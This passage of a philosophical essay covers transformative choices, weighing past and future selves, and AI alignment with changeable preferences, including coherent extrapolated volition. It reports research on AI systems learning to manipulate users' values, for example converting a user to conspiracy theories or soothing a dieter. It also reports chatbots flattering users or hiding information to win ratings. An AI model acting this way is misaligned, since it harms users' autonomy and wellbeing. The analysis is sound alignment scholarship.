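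Some invented numbers show why. Say there have been 3,000 customers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of similar cases, puts the probability that the next customer will be pleased at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* of the *n* customers so far were pleased. Here that is 3,001/3,002, or about 99.97%. Suppose that, to judge by the reports, a good visit is worth 50, and allow for a bad visit as terrible as −1,000. Then:

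EV = (3,001/3,002) × 50 + (1/3,002) × (−1,000) ≈ 49.65

Staying outside is worth 0, so Mary should go in, even though she knows nothing about what happens in the closet. Mixed reports can be usable too. If half of the people who try durian, a pungent fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a probability of 0.5 and decide based on how much she likes risk.

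Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agrees about the closet and about this simple version of the durian. She worries, however, that people's reactions vary widely in life's large decisions. She cites surveys in which parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, though she calls the evidence mixed. Someone who went by these averages might have to stay childless whatever they felt, which Paul finds bizarre. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, giving up the idea because of statistics.

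Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in it. Sally still wants to satisfy her own preferences and has learned something about what would satisfy them. They seem right about Sally, but Paul has a better answer in the case of a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation that would let him see. He would probably lose some of his skill at getting around, and his family would treat him differently. A scientist could tell him that he would be happier on balance, but he might reasonably want to understand the life he would be giving these things up for.

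The closet has also had thousands of customers, while a country without paid work has had none. Both *s* and *n* are therefore zero, and Laplace's formula gives a probability of 1/2. That figure comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption, so voters learn nothing about the country from it.

Dougherty and colleagues agree that life-changing decisions are hard, but blame familiar problems such as thin evidence and changing preferences. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Everyone knows what toothpaste is like, but we still struggle to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Whether Paul or her critics are right matters little to a voter today, since nobody has a well-supported value for *v* either way. It matters more to what a government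 should do next, because if the problem is thin evidence, trials and reports from early adopters could fix much of it.

### Why other people's reports may not apply

Laplace's rule assumes that the next customer is like the earlier ones. Sarah Moss argues that people facing a transformative experience often can't assume this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with an example in which half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one can't claim to know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous birth. Neither can a woman who hasn't decided, because she can't rule out that she belongs to the exceptional group.

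The overall figure can mislead. Suppose that 20% of women decline an epidural. Since 10% of them call the birth miraculous, 60% of the other women must do so for the overall figure to be 50% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%). The overall figure is therefore wrong for both groups.

Women at least know that epidurals matter, but nobody knows which traits separate people who would flourish in a life of 150 years from those who would be miserable. They might include curiosity, having children, or something no one has thought to measure. An AI system with detailed records of early patients could find some of these traits, but only after many people had taken the treatment and lived with it for decades.

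A defender of expected value could reply that people don't need to know a probability to act on one. A woman who thinks there is a 20% chance that she will decline the epidural can combine the two groups and get back to 50%. That is reasonable if she knows the groups and their sizes. Otherwise, 50% is the best guess available, and a small piece of news about her could overturn it. Moss's argument therefore leaves testimony with some value, but it is a good reason not to let an average that someone else states confidently override a person's own decision.

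### Choosing without a forecast

Paul suggests that people decide by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. They can answer this because they know how much they care about discovery. Someone who says no is choosing to remain who they are. Paul uses this to defend people who don't want children against the charge that they fail to see what is good for them. She argues that they can refuse without making a mistake, even if they would be happier as parents. She quotes Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a character offered a comfortable, managed life claims the right to be unhappy.

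Discovery alone can't justify choosing an experience, since being tortured would also be a discovery. A person has to weigh the value of discovery against whatever else they know about the outcome. Krishnamurthy treats a taste for new experiences as one more value in the ordinary calculation, so someone who loves novelty can rationally try Indian food for the first time even if they turn out not to like it.

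It also gives little help when both options are unfamiliar. If AI has already eliminated most jobs, voters might have to choose between a guaranteed income and a vast programme of invented work. Both would teach them something new, and they couldn't stay as they are. Paul says that in such cases people must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but a general wish to discover doesn't favour either. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes this criticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

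Callard's alternative is aspiration. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but they have a dim idea that there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and point towards a good the person does not yet fully grasp. The aspirant learns, tastes again and comes to value wine for better reasons. Callard thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, since many people spend years thinking and learning about it first.

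This account fits gradual change better than sudden change, because someone whose mind is altered overnight can't adjust their aim partway through. The wine student also has teachers who already know what good wine is like. A citizen of a country without paid work would have no such teachers, although monks, pensioners and rich people who don't work might have some useful advice.

*Transformative Choices* (Chang, 2015) describes how making a choice can itself transform a person. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone may become a different person by deciding to go, before she sees any patients there. Chang argues that when people commit themselves to an option, they can create a new reason for taking it. Without limits on this power, anyone could justify anything by choosing it, and a Mafioso could give himself a reason to shoot his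 enemy in the kneecaps. Chang therefore restricts it to cases where people's other reasons don't settle what to do, as the encyclopedia explains.

That condition is hard to apply to unfamiliar outcomes, because not knowing which of two options is better is different from knowing that the reasons on each side leave the matter open. One of the two lives might be far better, and committing to the other would not change that. Commitment may help the woman of sixty live wholeheartedly with whichever answer she gives, but it gives her no evidence that the answer is safe.

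All three proposals face a problem when someone other than the chooser has to live with the result. Wanting to know what parenthood is like is a poor reason to create a child, because the child has to live with that choice too. Chang also gives the painter Gauguin as an example of commitment. He left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti, but his family had made no such commitment. Parents considering a cochlear implant for a deaf baby usually have to decide before the child is three, and the child will then grow up in a hearing or a deaf community. The parents can't make the child's discovery, have its aspirations or commit on its behalf. They have to ask what would be good for the child, which Paul says is very hard to answer.

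### Whether the argument extends to a society

Paul's argument concerns one person's private choice about their own life. A vote to end paid work differs in ways that mostly make it easier to decide rationally.

Unlike a prospective parent, a society can have some of its members try a new way of life first. A government could pay the inhabitants of a few towns to live without jobs for ten years and then ask them how it went. Their reports would give everyone else some evidence about what such a life is like. The government would do better to draw the towns at random than to ask for volunteers, who probably dislike their jobs more than most people do. Even then, the residents would be living among people who still worked, so their reports might not show what life would be like if nobody did.

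Averages are also more useful to a government than to a person. A woman about to give birth wants to know whether her own chance of a miraculous birth is 10% or 60%. If the sample was representative, a health ministry planning for 100,000 births can expect about 50,000 miraculous ones without knowing which mothers will have them. Moss's problem is much smaller for the ministry, but it becomes a question of fairness if a predictable minority does badly. A policy that makes 60% of people better off and 40% miserable may have a good average, but the 40% could reasonably object to it.

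Many public reasons don't depend on what an outcome feels like. Voters can ask who would own the machines, whether a later government could cut the guaranteed income, and how citizens would bargain with a state that no longer needed their labour or their taxes. Political scientists and economists have imperfect evidence on questions like these. Krishnamurthy makes the same point about parents. One of the last two members of a dying culture might have a child to keep the culture alive, and might not care what parenthood is like.

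Paul agrees that objective moral values matter, but thinks they often fail to settle intensely personal choices. They are more likely to settle public ones. If the plan would leave everyone dependent on a single company, voters have good reason to reject it, however pleasant the mornings would be. If the plan raises no such moral objection, voters still need *v*, because what life would be like for millions of people is too important to ignore.

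The argument is strongest against changes that everyone must undergo at once and nobody can reverse. A society can't send a few towns ahead to live under a superintelligence and then decide whether the rest should follow. Paul mentions creating an AI that surpasses humans at everything as a decision full of unknowns. Altering the minds of a whole generation would be similar, because nobody would be left to compare the two conditions from outside. For changes that can be introduced piecemeal, such as longer lives or less paid work, the argument supports moving gradually, as Ullmann-Margalit also recommends for large personal decisions.

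Trials would not remove the problem of changing preferences. After ten years, the residents of the test towns might sincerely say that they never want to work again. Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational decision should consider only the preferences people have beforehand or also defer to those they can expect to have later. They think the question is especially pressing for effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A voter who loves her job could believe the residents and still not know how much their contentment should count against her present wish to keep working.

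## The case for weighing earlier and later selves together

If people moved to a town without paid work and came to love it, many observers would call the move a success. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to nudges, which steer people toward one option without taking the others away, as when a cafeteria lists its salads first. Under their as-judged-by-themselves test, a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off in their own judgment.

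The test works well when people already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's retirement plan but has never got around to it. She is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically, with a right to opt out. Mary is a harder case because she has no settled view about health insurance. She likes and keeps whichever plan someone signs her up for, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with better cover. Sunstein concludes that the test can rule out plans Mary would dislike, but that someone has to ask directly which of the others is better for her.

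Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in transformative choices. People may be happy whichever option they choose, so asking them afterwards doesn't produce a single answer. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing people's welfare directly might settle the matter, though measuring two very different lives on one scale may be hard.

Take a nurse who loves her job and has an offer to move to a town where nobody works for pay. With invented scores for the two lives:

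| | Keep nursing | Move |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse now | 7 | 4 |
| The nurse later, if she stays | 7 | 4 |
| The nurse later, if she moves | 3 | 9 |

If she stays, she will be glad she stayed, and if she moves, she will be glad she moved. Both options pass the test.

### Why being glad afterwards is not enough

Harman's example of the fourteen-year-old who would be glad to have had a baby shows that later gladness can be a poor reason to act. Harman calls the appeal to later gladness "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, and the as-judged-by-themselves test applies it on another person's behalf.

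In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust contentment. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster thought people often stop wanting things because they can't have them, without noticing that this is the reason. A former nurse who says she never wants to work again may have found a better life, or she may have stopped wanting a job because there are none. The same doubt arises about people who adapt to a disability, although they may also know something that outsiders don't. Offering some of the town's residents their old jobs back would partly test whether they had stopped wanting work because there was none.

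Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that asking people both before and after a nudge also fails. This test would rule out nudging the nurse into moving because she would later be grateful, since she doesn't want to move now. But suppose someone without children scores childlessness at 120 and parenthood at 128. If they adopt, they will score parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They prefer being a parent at both times, so a nudge toward adoption passes the test, even though it takes them from a life they value highly to one they hardly value.

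People will regret some choices whichever option they take. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

### Adding up the selves

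Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group whose members exist at different times. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all of them, much as a chairperson might choose for a committee. Each self scores the whole life, and the value of that life is the weighted average of the scores from the selves who would exist in it. With one present self and one later self:

*V* = *w* × (present self's score) + (1 − *w*) × (later self's score)

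Here *w* is the weight that the present self gives to its own score. For the nurse:

- Staying: 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7
- Moving: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Moving scores higher than staying only if *w* is below 0.4. If she counts both selves equally, moving scores 6.5 and she should stay. The 3 that her changed self would give to nursing isn't included in the sum, because that self won't exist if she stays. That score only explains why she would be glad to have moved.

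The method can also account for risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the changed self will dislike the town and score the move at 2. The later self's expected score falls from 9 to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so moving is now worth 4*w* + 7.6(1 − *w*) = 7.6 − 3.6*w*. That is above 7 only if *w* is below about 0.17. For a nurse who gives her present self a weight of one third, moving scores above 7 without this risk and below 7 with it, so she should now stay.

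Pettigrew bases his replacement test for nudges on these sums. A nudge is legitimate only if the option it promotes has the higher weighted sum for the person both before and after the choice. With a weight of ¾ on the present self, the unhappy adopter's life as a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Remaining childless scores 120, so the nudge fails, as it should. For Mary and the nurse, nudges in both directions pass the original test. They can't both pass the new one, because at most one option can have the higher sum before the choice.

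In a less comfortable example from Pettigrew, someone scores childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but after adopting a child would score childlessness at 4 and parenthood at 128. He first says that a government nudge towards adopting seems plainly wrong, since the person prefers to remain childless. With the same weights of ¾ for present scores and ¼ for later ones, though, parenthood gets ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and childlessness gets 10, so he concludes that the nudge would be legitimate. Anyone who still thinks it wrong has to say that present preferences have some authority beyond their weight in the sum.

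In practice, the test would permit few such nudges, because the government has to know the weights. It could learn something about them from what people say and from their past choices. Ordinary pension policy already raises the problem, since whether a nudge to save more serves someone's aims depends on how much they care about themselves at seventy. Many people have never thought about this, and for them Pettigrew would allow the nudge only on strong evidence that they would set their weights in its favour if they did. Otherwise, he says, a powerful body would be shaping what its citizens want, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. A company whose assistant advises millions of people would have similar power.

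### Who sets the weights

The nurse's decision depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.4, so it matters how *w* is set. Pettigrew thinks people have something like moral duties to their other selves, and owe each one some weight unless its values are abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more weight, and so may future selves who will bear most of the consequences. Beyond that, people may favour the selves who feel closest to them, as they favour their own families.

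These considerations conflict for the nurse. She would spend decades in the town, which is a reason to lower *w*, but she may hardly recognize the woman who would enjoy living there, which permits her to raise *w*. The theory does not determine whether she should use 0.3 or 0.5.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory offers only limited guidance, though probably no less than any other decision theory could. In Burri's example, Fernando can commit 10% of his future pension payments to charity. He wants to do so now, but he knows that once he retires he would rather commission portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because he is psychologically closer to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the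 same reasoning, she should bind herself to the portraits. But she could at least as reasonably give more weight to her more generous self, and Pettigrew's theory can also allow that.

Pettigrew accepts that rationality alone puts few limits on how much weight a person gives her earlier and later selves, but argues that some weights are still more reasonable than others. This answer is tolerable for a person deciding about her own life. It is worse for an AI system that has to act for her, because the system's developer could reach almost any conclusion by adjusting a weight she has never considered.

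Longer lives add a difficulty that the nurse doesn't face. Pettigrew assumes that the weights add up to 1, but admits that this is doubtful when one option contains more selves than another. Suppose the woman of sixty will live to 85 without the treatment and to 150 with it, with one self for each year. Whether we average the selves' scores or add them then matters more than any plausible choice of weights. If the selves in the short life would all score it at 7 and those in the long life would all score theirs at 6, the average favours the short life, even though the long one has 65 more good years. Adding the scores instead favours the long life, by 90 × 6 = 540 to 25 × 7 = 175. But a long life whose selves all scored it at only 2 would also win, with 180.

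### Whether two selves use the same scale

The sums also assume that a point means the same to each self. The person in the earlier example would score parenthood at 128 after adopting. If we divide all of that later self's scores by ten, parenthood gets 12.8 and childlessness 0.4. The later self still prefers parenthood by the same ratio, but parenthood now comes to ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12.8 = 9.2, which is below 12, so the recommendation reverses. The case for adopting therefore depends on the claim that the parent would care ten times as much as the smaller scores imply, and not just use bigger numbers.

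Pettigrew, who devotes a chapter of his book to the problem, considers the zero-one rule, which sets every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Applied to the nurse's two options alone, it gives 1 for staying and 1 − *w* for moving, so she should stay unless her present self has no weight. That is far too conservative, because someone who mildly preferred their present life could never have reason to leave it. Other methods rely on differences in value that are the same size for both selves. If a night of toothache would be equally bad for the nurse in either life, she could measure each self's preference by how many such nights it would accept to get the life it prefers.

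This seems workable for the nurse, who will have the same body and many of the same friends. It would be much harder for someone considering a change to their mind that would stop them feeling pain or boredom, because the change might leave nothing to serve as the common unit.

### Whether the later self is a stranger

Paul, who reviewed the book for *The Philosophical Review* in 2022, objects to how the method has people look at their own futures. Suppose the nurse reads what former nurses in the town say, works out that her later self would score the move at 9, and enters the number. She is considering her later self's wishes as she might consider a stranger's. Paul thinks choosing one's own life should involve seeing oneself in it, and a number from other people's reports doesn't make that possible.

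In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew accepts part of the description, saying that he treats himself as a "corporate entity" when he thinks about whether to adopt a child. One reply is that similar selves can be given more weight. According to Burri, Pettigrew argues that this protects people against alienation and stops them from dropping their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy. But people also give strangers less weight than friends, so this reply limits a dissimilar self's influence while leaving her a stranger.

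Pettigrew's article on nudges suggests a better reply. He responds to the objection that predicting a person's values from statistics about similar people denies that the person chooses freely. If nearly everyone chooses an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain, he argues, an observer can predict the next person's choice without denying that it is free. Similarly, the nurse can learn from others what she would come to care about, and she will still be the one who cares about it.

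Paul seems right that a number leaves something out, as it did for the blind man considering an operation. But it would be worse for the nurse to ignore her later self because she can't imagine that self. Parents save for a baby's education without knowing what the adult will be like, and few people think they are treating the child as a stranger.

### When an AI system causes the change

Pettigrew's method works best when the later self's values come from the life itself, as a parent's come from living with a child. An AI system may be able to produce those values more directly. Suppose one could make the nurse so enthusiastic about the town that her later self would score the move at 30. Moving would then be worth 4*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 − 26*w*, which beats staying for any *w* below about 0.88. Unless her present self has nearly all the weight, a system that is good enough at pleasing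 people can make moving score higher than staying by changing what she values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training methods can reward this kind of influence. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developer has trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

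Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. In the standard version, the world is in a state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed function *R* scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable *θ* for everything in a person's mind that affects how they score things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The scoring function becomes *R*_θ, and an action can change the person as well as the world:

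*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The transition probability is the probability that the world and the person's mind will be in particular states at the next step, given their present states and what the system does. A person can score the same event differently in different states of mind. If no way of acting is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which scores count.

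In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob scores the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will break even after two steps and be 100 points ahead after three, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching. If influence leads to a higher average score than the best the system could achieve without it, influence becomes the best plan over a long enough planning period.

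They compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different rule about whose scores count:

| Notion | What the system aims for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the person scores each moment as it happens | Converting Bob pays |
| Final reward | The highest total by the standards of the person's last state of mind | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even over one step |
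| Initial reward | The highest total by the standards of the first state of mind | It can lock in early preferences or make the later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total by the standards the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on those standards, and harmful influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time total, provided the person's mind develops as it would have without the system | Often the system can do almost nothing |
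| Myopic reward | The best score at the next step only | The system is less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of standards that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standards, and pursuing them can lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | A result at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of standards, with no further gain possible for one at no cost to another | Often only inaction qualifies |

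Initial reward can be unsafe, even though a system that ignores later preferences has no obvious reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could get him to pursue it, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway, even though he loses 10 points per step. Initial reward could also lead a therapy chatbot to encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when the training began.

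Optimizing only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later reduces the user's trust in the recommender, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Standard training from human feedback has features of both the myopic and the final notion. People rate a chatbot's answer after they have read it, so the chatbot can get a high rating by flattering them or hiding information.

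For a person with one earlier and one later self, final reward amounts to setting Pettigrew's *w* at 0, and initial reward to setting it at 1. A value in between would reduce both faults, but the nurse's case shows that it would leave the incentive to manufacture an enthusiastic later self. The present self could give no weight to any self that a company had produced for its own purposes, much as Pettigrew allows people to do with abhorrent selves, but she would need a way to identify those selves.

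ParetoUD avoids weights by letting any one set of preferences rule out an action. In the nurse's case, an assistant could not encourage the move, because her present self prefers nursing. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend only doing nothing, since that always passes. The rule also favours whatever would have happened without the system, which may be hard to identify. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think developers will have to choose between systems that are too cautious and systems that embody contestable judgments about acceptable influence. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

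### Which changes count as legitimate

Introducing a friend to opera can change their preferences without wronging them. Nora Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* examines what separates such changes from illegitimate ones, and argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. The danger of preventing change is easy to overlook. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that a personalized assistant targets the user's current preferences, as far as it can infer them, and so fails to allow for changes in the user or in society.

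One plausible criterion is how far the person directed the change. Pettigrew's book describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. His friend Gail has the balance he wants, so he could spend more time with her and let her influence him. He could hardly complain of manipulation, because he would have chosen both the change and its source. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent a wish like his, because it scores what happens in the world and not the change from one set of preferences to another, but they suggest adding a way to score that change.

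Appealing to self-direction settles fewer cases than it seems to. Fernando directs his own future when he commits his pension to charity, but once he retires, his younger self's decision will seem to him like someone else's. And the nurse can't direct a change very well if she doesn't understand what she would become.

Kanwal and Tran instead propose several limits. A system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The person should still endorse the course of events at the end, and the system should not shift their preferences and beliefs beyond a set limit. The limits have to work together, because a thoroughly converted Bob could have no conflict among his preferences and endorse everything that happened to him. Only the limit on influence would protect him, but it would also restrict a good teacher, and someone still has to decide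 how much change is too much.

Two studies of AI systems distinguish changing a user's values from correcting factual errors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real conversations with chatbots, looks for cases in which the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. It counts confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without thinking, but not corrections of factual errors. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores AI assistants, deducts 5 points for pressing users to abandon a value they have stated and 3 for subtler steering, such as unsolicited counterarguments. On a separate scale for misinformation, it deducts 7 points for letting a false statement pass without comment.

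This rule is sensible for everyday conversations but harder to apply to unfamiliar outcomes. If the nurse says a life without work would be empty, she may be stating a value or predicting how she would feel. An assistant that told her how contented the town's residents are would correct her prediction and quite possibly change her values too.

Experiments suggest that conversations with AI already influence people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a chatbot made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, depending on how the researchers had directed it, and the shifts were still present 14 days later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's value priorities shift temporarily toward a personal focus after they interact with language models. These changes are far smaller than a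 transformation such as becoming a parent, but people talk to these systems far more often than they decide whether to have a child.

A changed answer doesn't always mean the person has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied more or less at random, perhaps from tiredness or inattention. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. They also found that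 records of people's choices reveal little about why the answers changed, so to tell the two apart, a developer would probably also have to ask people for their reasons.

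## The case for following what people would want if better informed

A developer who asks people for their reasons will find that some rest on mistakes. Suppose the woman of sixty turned down the life-extending treatment because she expected to spend the extra decades in a nursing home. In fact the treatment slows ageing, and at 100 she would be about as fit as most people are at 70. She wants to put off a long decline, which the treatment would do.

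In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for but no diamond. Unlike the nurse, who would be glad whichever life she chose, Fred will be glad only if he gets box B, because he wanted the diamond all along.

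The obvious remedy is to tell Fred where the diamond is and the woman how the treatment works. Idealized preferences matter when informing people isn't enough, because a person can't take in everything relevant, or because an AI system has to act for millions of people and can't brief each of them. Someone then has to estimate what people would want if they knew. Whether acting on that estimate wrongs them is a separate question.

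### What the informed self knows

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, without anyone praising or scolding them, and the desires that survive count as rational. If a woman deciding whether to live to 150 dreads being very old because the only very old person she knew as a child was a miserable great-aunt, her dread might fade. Brandt counted only information available at the time, which keeps the test usable. But nobody has lived to 150, so her dread might survive only because the facts that would remove it don't exist yet.

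An informed person's wants can be a poor guide for someone who lacks the information. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but their informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. In his 1986 version of the view, Peter Railton therefore considers what the informed self would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

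The economist John Harsanyi wanted to add up preferences across a society, and he counted what people would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also left out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. That exclusion is a moral judgment, since a sadist may know all the facts and reason perfectly well.

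All three accounts imply that Fred should get box B, but they can conflict over a plan for a country without paid work. A manager might oppose the plan because he can't bear to see his former subordinates idle and happy. If his resentment survives reflection on the facts, it passes Brandt's test, but Harsanyi would not count it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wanted to apply this kind of correction to the whole of humanity. A superintelligent AI would model the minds of everyone alive and estimate what each person would want after four changes:

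- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster and better, and so see a simpler way to get what they want.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is no reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the AI would not count the wish to kill.
- They have grown up further together, arguing with and learning from other people instead of reflecting alone in a padded cell.

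The AI would also track how far to trust its estimates. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as when someone might want either of two things tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, such as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. If the distance is long, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible. Between friends, Yudkowsky allows only short distances, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's own choice stands. He allows an AI to go further because its abilities call for different precautions.

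The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agree. Strong, settled wishes would count for more than weak or confused ones, and Yudkowsky suggests that 10% of humanity with the first kind might counter 60% with the second. He gives no formula, but to use invented numbers, 10 people whose wishes each had a strength of 8 would outweigh 60 people whose wishes each had a strength of 1, by 80 to 60. He expects more agreement than today, partly because many disputes rest on factual errors and partly because the hatreds of opposing groups cancel out while goodwill adds up. If people's improved wishes were still evenly split over paid work, the AI would leave the question open.

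Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves might place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, a warning that voters would come to regret abolishing paid work could count even if nobody today understood why they would regret it, but an equally obscure recommendation to abolish it would count for little. As with refusals in medicine, setting a lower bar for prevention makes sense only if leaving things alone is tolerable.

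### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky intended the process to be temporary. Its main purpose was to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. The programmers' mistakes would then not have to last. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

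Before the final launch, the programmers could stop the AI but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was necessary, and he saw that even a good future would contain things that horrify people now. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone, but most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge vetoed everything shocking, that would bring back the uninformed judgments the process was supposed to correct, but a judge who tolerated everything would provide no protection against a bad outcome.

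Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. Without one, if 80% of humanity remained selfish even after the improvements, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this a real possibility, and his only safeguard was that the judge or the programmers could refuse to go ahead.

### What Yudkowsky has said since

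When Yudkowsky called his 2004 essay already obsolete in the essay itself, he was making a narrower change than the retraction of the whole idea that readers sometimes take it for. He had confused a way of deciding what to build next with a way of running the world people would live in. Rules that demand broad agreement might suit a government, but at the start they could make the programmers' choices almost impossible to undo. He therefore made those rules optional additions, including the one that makes preventing things easier than bringing them about.

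Yudkowsky still presents the proposal as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that he and others revised until 2023. But he now recommends it only to builders who are extremely confident they can give an AI a very complicated goal. He thinks developers' first AI should carry out limited tasks, and that they might agree in advance to try extrapolated volition with their second.

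He also suggests a check on a selfish majority. The AI would separately work out what the project's contributors would want, and their improved selves could accept or reject humanity's result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. The check protects minorities that the contributors happen to care about, but it gives a small, self-selected group a veto over everyone's future.

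Thomas Cederborg found a flaw that shows how much depends on the details. One way to combine conflicting wishes is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates have limited influence and can spend most of it on the decisions they care about most. A strongly committed minority could then protect animals, for instance, even if most people didn't care. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates can't agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. Now suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. If heaven is worth 1, then failing to agree is worth this much to everyone else:

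0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Getting nothing is worth 0, slightly better. The 1% could therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell, and everyone else would do better to accept. Yudkowsky conceded the point in 2023. He added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to put the proposal into practice.

### An adviser who has lived every life

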